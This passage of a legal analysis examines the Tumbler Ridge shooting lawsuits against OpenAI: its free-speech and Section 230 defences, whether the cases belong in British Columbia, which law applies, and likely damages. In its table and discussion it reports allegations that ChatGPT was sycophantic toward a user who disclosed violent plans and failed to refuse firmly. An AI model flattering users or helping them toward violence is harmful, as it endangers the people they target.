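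Other courts have also narrowed the defence this year. In April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case against Meta continue. Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) argues that the opinion "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the statute there. That decision does not bind Corley, but a Ninth Circuit ruling in *California v. Meta* does. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticises that ruling because a company that loses a Section 230 argument can no longer appeal immediately. If OpenAI raised the defence and lost, it would probably have to start handing over internal records before a higher court considered the question.

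Courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage, according to a July article co-written by Jonathan Blavin, a lawyer who defends AI companies and represented Character Technologies (Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

### The design choices compared

Each defence is stronger against some of the alleged defects than others. The ratings below are estimates based on the cases above, because no court has applied either defence to these allegations.

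| Alleged design choice | Exposure to the First Amendment | Exposure to Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rules on violent content, including "assume best intentions" | Highest: a choice about which subjects to discuss | Low: OpenAI wrote the rules and ChatGPT the answers |
| No firm refusal after a user reveals a plan | Medium to high, depending on how narrow the duty is | Low |
| Sycophancy and human-like speech | Medium to high: the harm comes through words, often slowly | Lowest: OpenAI trained the tendency into the model |
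| Memory on by default | Low to medium: a setting, but it works by changing answers | Low: users supply the details, but OpenAI chooses how to use them |
| Rushed safety testing | Low in itself, higher if the only harm came from answers | Low |
| Letting banned users return | Lowest: the fault does not depend on any answer | Highest, though still doubtful |

It is hard to say whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's sycophancy. A law requiring chatbots to disagree with their users would clearly interfere with expression. But OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update, so it could hardly defend that behaviour as something it wanted to express.

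The account system is nearly the opposite of the rules on violence, because a check on new accounts has nothing to do with ideas. A court has already gone further than the families ask. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026) describes how the woman suing OpenAI over her alleged stalker sought an order in April 2026 to keep him off ChatGPT and stop him from opening new accounts. Ho (2026), in *A California Court Just Ordered OpenAI to Ban a User From ChatGPT*, reports that a San Francisco judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep the man locked out, and objects that the judge did not consider the First Amendment. The objection has some force when a court bans a person from a place where he reads and writes, but much less when OpenAI itself chose to ban someone and failed to enforce the ban.

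Section 230 is a greater threat to this allegation because courts have often treated the decision to give someone an account as part of publishing. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), a judge in Corley's court used that reasoning to dismiss a suit accusing Twitter of letting the Islamic State open accounts. But Van Rootselaar used her account to talk to ChatGPT, not to reach other people as the Islamic State did. Unless the families blame OpenAI for something she published, it is hard to see whose content the company would be immune for.

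## California law or British Columbia law

OpenAI's free-speech and Section 230 defences come from American law. Yet the company has also asked Judge Corley to send the cases to British Columbia, where a court would not apply either defence directly. Where the cases should be heard is a separate question from which law should decide them, because American judges can apply Canadian law and sometimes have to.

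The choice of law may matter more for the design claims than the place of trial. British Columbia has no strict product liability, so if its law governs, the seventh cause of action would probably fail even if the trial is held in San Francisco. No report up to 6 December 2026 mentions a ruling on either question. The latest order that The Canadian Press describes, issued by Corley on 3 December, dealt only with the secrecy of the chats.

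### An air crash in Scotland

Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a judge can dismiss a case she has the power to hear if a court in another country is much better placed to hear it. The leading American case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981).

In 1976 a small charter plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. Piper had built the plane in Pennsylvania, and an Ohio company had made its propellers. Gaynell Reyno, a California lawyer's secretary, became the legal representative of the passengers' estates and sued both companies in the United States. She admitted that she sued there because American law was more favourable. It offered strict liability, which Scottish law did not.

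The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her suit. It held that a change to less favourable law should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the remedy abroad is so poor that it is "no remedy at all". It also gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American plaintiff's, since a foreigner is less likely to have chosen the court for convenience.

The resemblance to Tumbler Ridge is uncomfortable for the families, who are also foreigners suing an American manufacturer over deaths in their own country. Their lawyers have been frank that they chose California for its higher potential damages and partly because Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering (CHCH, *Victims of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting suing OpenAI and founder*). Jay Edelson expected to seek more than US$1 billion, according to battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely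 to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Maya Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, first sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). When the California suits began, her lawyers said they were withdrawing that suit, according to National Post's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI can cite the first suit as evidence that a British Columbia court could hear the case.

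### Witnesses on both sides of the border

OpenAI has to show that British Columbia offers an adequate alternative, and that convenience and the public interest strongly favour hearing the case there. The first should be fairly easy to show. A judge can make dismissal conditional on the company's promise to accept the Canadian court's jurisdiction, hand over its records and pay any judgment.

When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in Ontario, however, it argued that the courts there had no jurisdiction. It lost its appeal in November, as The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports. The families will presumably point out the contrast with OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, though, because a dispute over training data has weaker ties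 to any one place than a shooting does.

OpenAI's strongest argument on convenience, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), is that a California court cannot summon police officers, mental-health providers, school officials or much of the evidence on causation. According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account was in California.

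Both sides are probably right, because the design claims need evidence from both California and British Columbia. The people who trained GPT-4o and the records of how they did it are presumably mostly in San Francisco, while the evidence about Van Rootselaar's state of mind, the police visits and the guns is mostly in British Columbia.

The Ninth Circuit faced a similar division in *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), in which New Zealanders sued over a plane crash in New Zealand. Evidence about the plane's equipment was largely in North America, and evidence about the crash was in New Zealand. The court upheld dismissal because the manufacturers could take their own evidence to New Zealand, while an American judge could not compel production of much of the evidence located there. OpenAI can likewise take its training records to Vancouver. The argument is weaker for former employees, because OpenAI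 no longer controls them and a Canadian court could not simply order them to testify.

*Lueck* also weakens the plaintiffs' argument about compensation. According to McIntyre, they told Corley that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. In *Lueck*, the Ninth Circuit found New Zealand's remedy adequate even though the country had replaced most injury lawsuits with a state compensation scheme. A judge following that decision could easily find British Columbia's remedy adequate too, though funeral costs may feel like no remedy to a parent whose child died.

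The families have better support in *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000). Young Dominican baseball players sued in San Francisco, alleging that a San Francisco Giants scout had abused them in the Dominican Republic. The Ninth Circuit reversed the *forum non conveniens* dismissal and called the doctrine an "exceptional tool". OpenAI, like the Giants, is based in San Francisco, and its terms of use require many user disputes to be heard in courts there. The victims never agreed to those terms, but OpenAI can hardly argue that San Francisco is an inconvenient place for a trial.

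The public interest is harder to assess. OpenAI argues, in remarks quoted by MLex, that the suits will overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices", and that California has only a generalised interest in "companies that happen to be headquartered in the state". This argument fits the reporting claim and much of the causation evidence fairly well, but it understates California's interest in the design claims. If GPT-4o was defective, people in San Francisco made the decisions that caused the defect, and users in California faced the same danger.

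### The province as a plaintiff

British Columbia's attorney general announced in July that the province planned legal action, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026), so the province's decision to sue in California was not simply a response to OpenAI's motion.

The families can now say that the government whose interests OpenAI invokes prefers to litigate in San Francisco. The suit also helps them answer OpenAI's objection about evidence, because the province and the school district, as parties, must hand over relevant records in their control. Those records include some of the material OpenAI said it could not obtain, but not material held by the federal RCMP or private individuals. Some medical records may also belong to a separate health authority.

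But OpenAI can also argue that the province's suit puts British Columbia's policing, schools and health care in dispute between the parties themselves, and that a jury in San Francisco should not have to judge them. If the province wants to recover public spending, part of its claim may depend on British Columbia statutes. The province's preference for San Francisco also doesn't make it easier for Canadian witnesses to attend.

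OpenAI has asked to be tried in British Columbia, even though the province is suing it, probably more because of the law there than because of the travel. If a California court dismissed the cases for *forum non conveniens*, British Columbia law would very likely apply. In *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the law of the place where a tort occurred governs the claim. In the earlier *Moran v. Pyle* (1975), a man in Saskatchewan had died from an electric shock while changing a light bulb made in Ontario. The court treated the tort as having occurred in Saskatchewan, where the man died. A judge in Vancouver would probably place the Tumbler Ridge torts in British Columbia for the same reason.

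### California's three-step test

If the cases stay in San Francisco, Corley must use California's own method for choosing between laws, known as the governmental-interest test. It has three steps:

1. Compare the two places' laws on the issue in dispute. If they are the same, there is nothing to choose.
2. If they differ, ask whether each place has a real interest in applying its law to these facts. If only one does, apply that place's law.
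3. If both do, apply the law of the place whose policy would suffer more if the court set it aside.

Judges take the steps separately for each issue, so California law could govern one part of a claim and British Columbia law another.

The first step is simple for strict liability, because California has it and British Columbia does not. At the second step, California has an interest in making companies that design products there pay for the harm those products do. The families can argue that British Columbia has no interest in applying its more lenient rule, since that would protect a Californian company from claims by the province's own residents.

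OpenAI's answer comes from *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma in 1957, moved to California and fell ill decades later. An Oklahoma statute barred his claim because too much time had passed since the boiler he blamed was installed. The manufacturer was not an Oklahoma company, but the California Supreme Court held that Oklahoma had an interest in protecting outside businesses that operated there. It applied the Oklahoma statute even though the man had become a California resident. British Columbia could similarly have an interest in letting foreign companies offer software there without liability for harm they took reasonable care to avoid.

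The location of the conduct matters at the third step. OpenAI can also cite *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit held that having American headquarters in California was not enough to apply the state's consumer law to Honda buyers across the country. The families can reply that they are suing over what OpenAI's staff did in California, not only over where the company has its offices. The question looks close, but OpenAI may be slightly ahead because the injuries and all the injured people were in British Columbia.

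The families have a stronger case for applying California law to damages. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law would have limited his family's compensation to less than US$2,000. The California Supreme Court held that Mexico had no interest in applying this limit, because the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and the defendants were Californians. *Hurtado* is not a perfect match for Tumbler Ridge, because the crash happened in California, and OpenAI could rely on *McCann* here too. But the families could plausibly lose on strict liability and still have a jury assess their losses under California law.

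The two sides' filings are inconsistent about which law they expect to apply. In September, OpenAI told the court that the cases raised "significant issues of British Columbia law", Weichel reports. But according to McIntyre, its November argument about psychotherapists relied on California law. OpenAI was not necessarily conceding that California law applies, since defendants often argue in the alternative and Mark Stacey had relied on a California case. Still, a California court normally applies its own law to an issue unless a party asks it to apply another.

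### Negligent design in British Columbia

Canadian common law generally requires an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A buyer can sometimes sue a seller under sale-of-goods legislation without proving negligence, but the people at the school had bought nothing from OpenAI. The design case would therefore depend entirely on the sixth cause of action, negligent design.

Canadian courts also weigh a design's risks against its benefits. In *Rentway v. Laidlaw* (1989), about a truck whose headlights went out after a tyre came apart, an Ontario judge set out factors that other Canadian courts have since used. They include the product's usefulness, the likelihood of injury, the availability of a safer design that would still work at a reasonable price, and the manufacturer's ability to spread the cost of a change.

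These resemble the *Barker* factors, but the burden of proof would never shift to OpenAI. Under *Rentway* the families would have to identify the defect, show that it created a substantial likelihood of harm, and prove that a safer and economically feasible alternative existed. They also could not use the consumer-expectations test. Their proposals for firmer refusals and better account checks are useful evidence in California, but under *Rentway* they would have to prove that such alternatives were safer and feasible. If nobody could say how often a stricter ChatGPT would have turned away harmless users, the missing evidence would count against the families instead of OpenAI.

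With only the negligence claim left, the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product would matter much less.

The families would still need to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, and Canadian courts can be cautious about finding one when a third person caused the harm. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers stole an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, leaving one of them with a severe brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the injured boy no duty. Theft was foreseeable, but no evidence suggested that the garage should have expected a thief to drive dangerously. The families have much more evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's account over talk of violence.

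Moving the cases to Canada would also weaken OpenAI's legal protections. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but does not apply directly to private lawsuits, though judges develop the common law with its values in mind. Canada has no close equivalent of Section 230 that would reliably protect the company. OpenAI might do best if the cases stay in San Francisco and Corley applies British Columbia's tort law. It would then keep its First Amendment protection, because an American court would still be ordering it to pay.

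### What each family could recover

British Columbia's Family Compensation Act lets a dead person's spouse, parents and children sue for their financial losses. Stacey, for example, could claim for the income and household help his wife would have provided. Parents can seldom show that they depended financially on a 12-year-old, so they may recover little beyond funeral expenses. They cannot recover for grief or the loss of the child's company, and brothers and sisters have no claim under the Act. California law does not compensate grief itself either, but parents can recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship, with no general cap on the amount.

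Survivors face a different limit, on damages for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life. The Supreme Court of Canada capped these at C$100,000 in three cases decided together in 1978, and inflation has raised the cap to somewhere between C$450,000 and C$500,000. The cap does not apply to compensation for lost earnings or future care, which could come to millions of dollars for a child as badly injured as Gebala.

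British Columbia's rule on shared fault is better for the families than California's. In British Columbia, when several wrongdoers cause an injury, a plaintiff who was not at fault can collect the full award from any of them. In California, OpenAI would pay only its own share of the non-economic damages. The table shows the difference with invented figures. It assumes that a court puts 10 per cent of the fault on OpenAI and values each plaintiff's non-economic loss at US$10 million before any limit.

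| Plaintiff | Economic loss | OpenAI pays under California law | OpenAI pays under British Columbia law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely injured child | US$2 million | US$3 million | About US$2.35 million |
| Parent of a child who died | US$20,000 (funeral) | US$1.02 million | About US$20,000 |

The injured child would lose less than a quarter of the award under British Columbia law, while the bereaved parent would lose nearly all of it. The child's loss would grow with OpenAI's share of the fault. At 50 per cent, OpenAI would owe the child US$7 million in California but still about US$2.35 million in British Columbia.

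Punitive damages would probably widen the difference. Canadian courts allow them but keep them modest. In *Whiten v. Pilot* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada restored a C$1 million award against an insurer that had wrongly accused a family of burning down its own house, but described the amount as high. An American jury could award far more, and Edelson's figure of US$1 billion is hard to imagine without a large punitive award.
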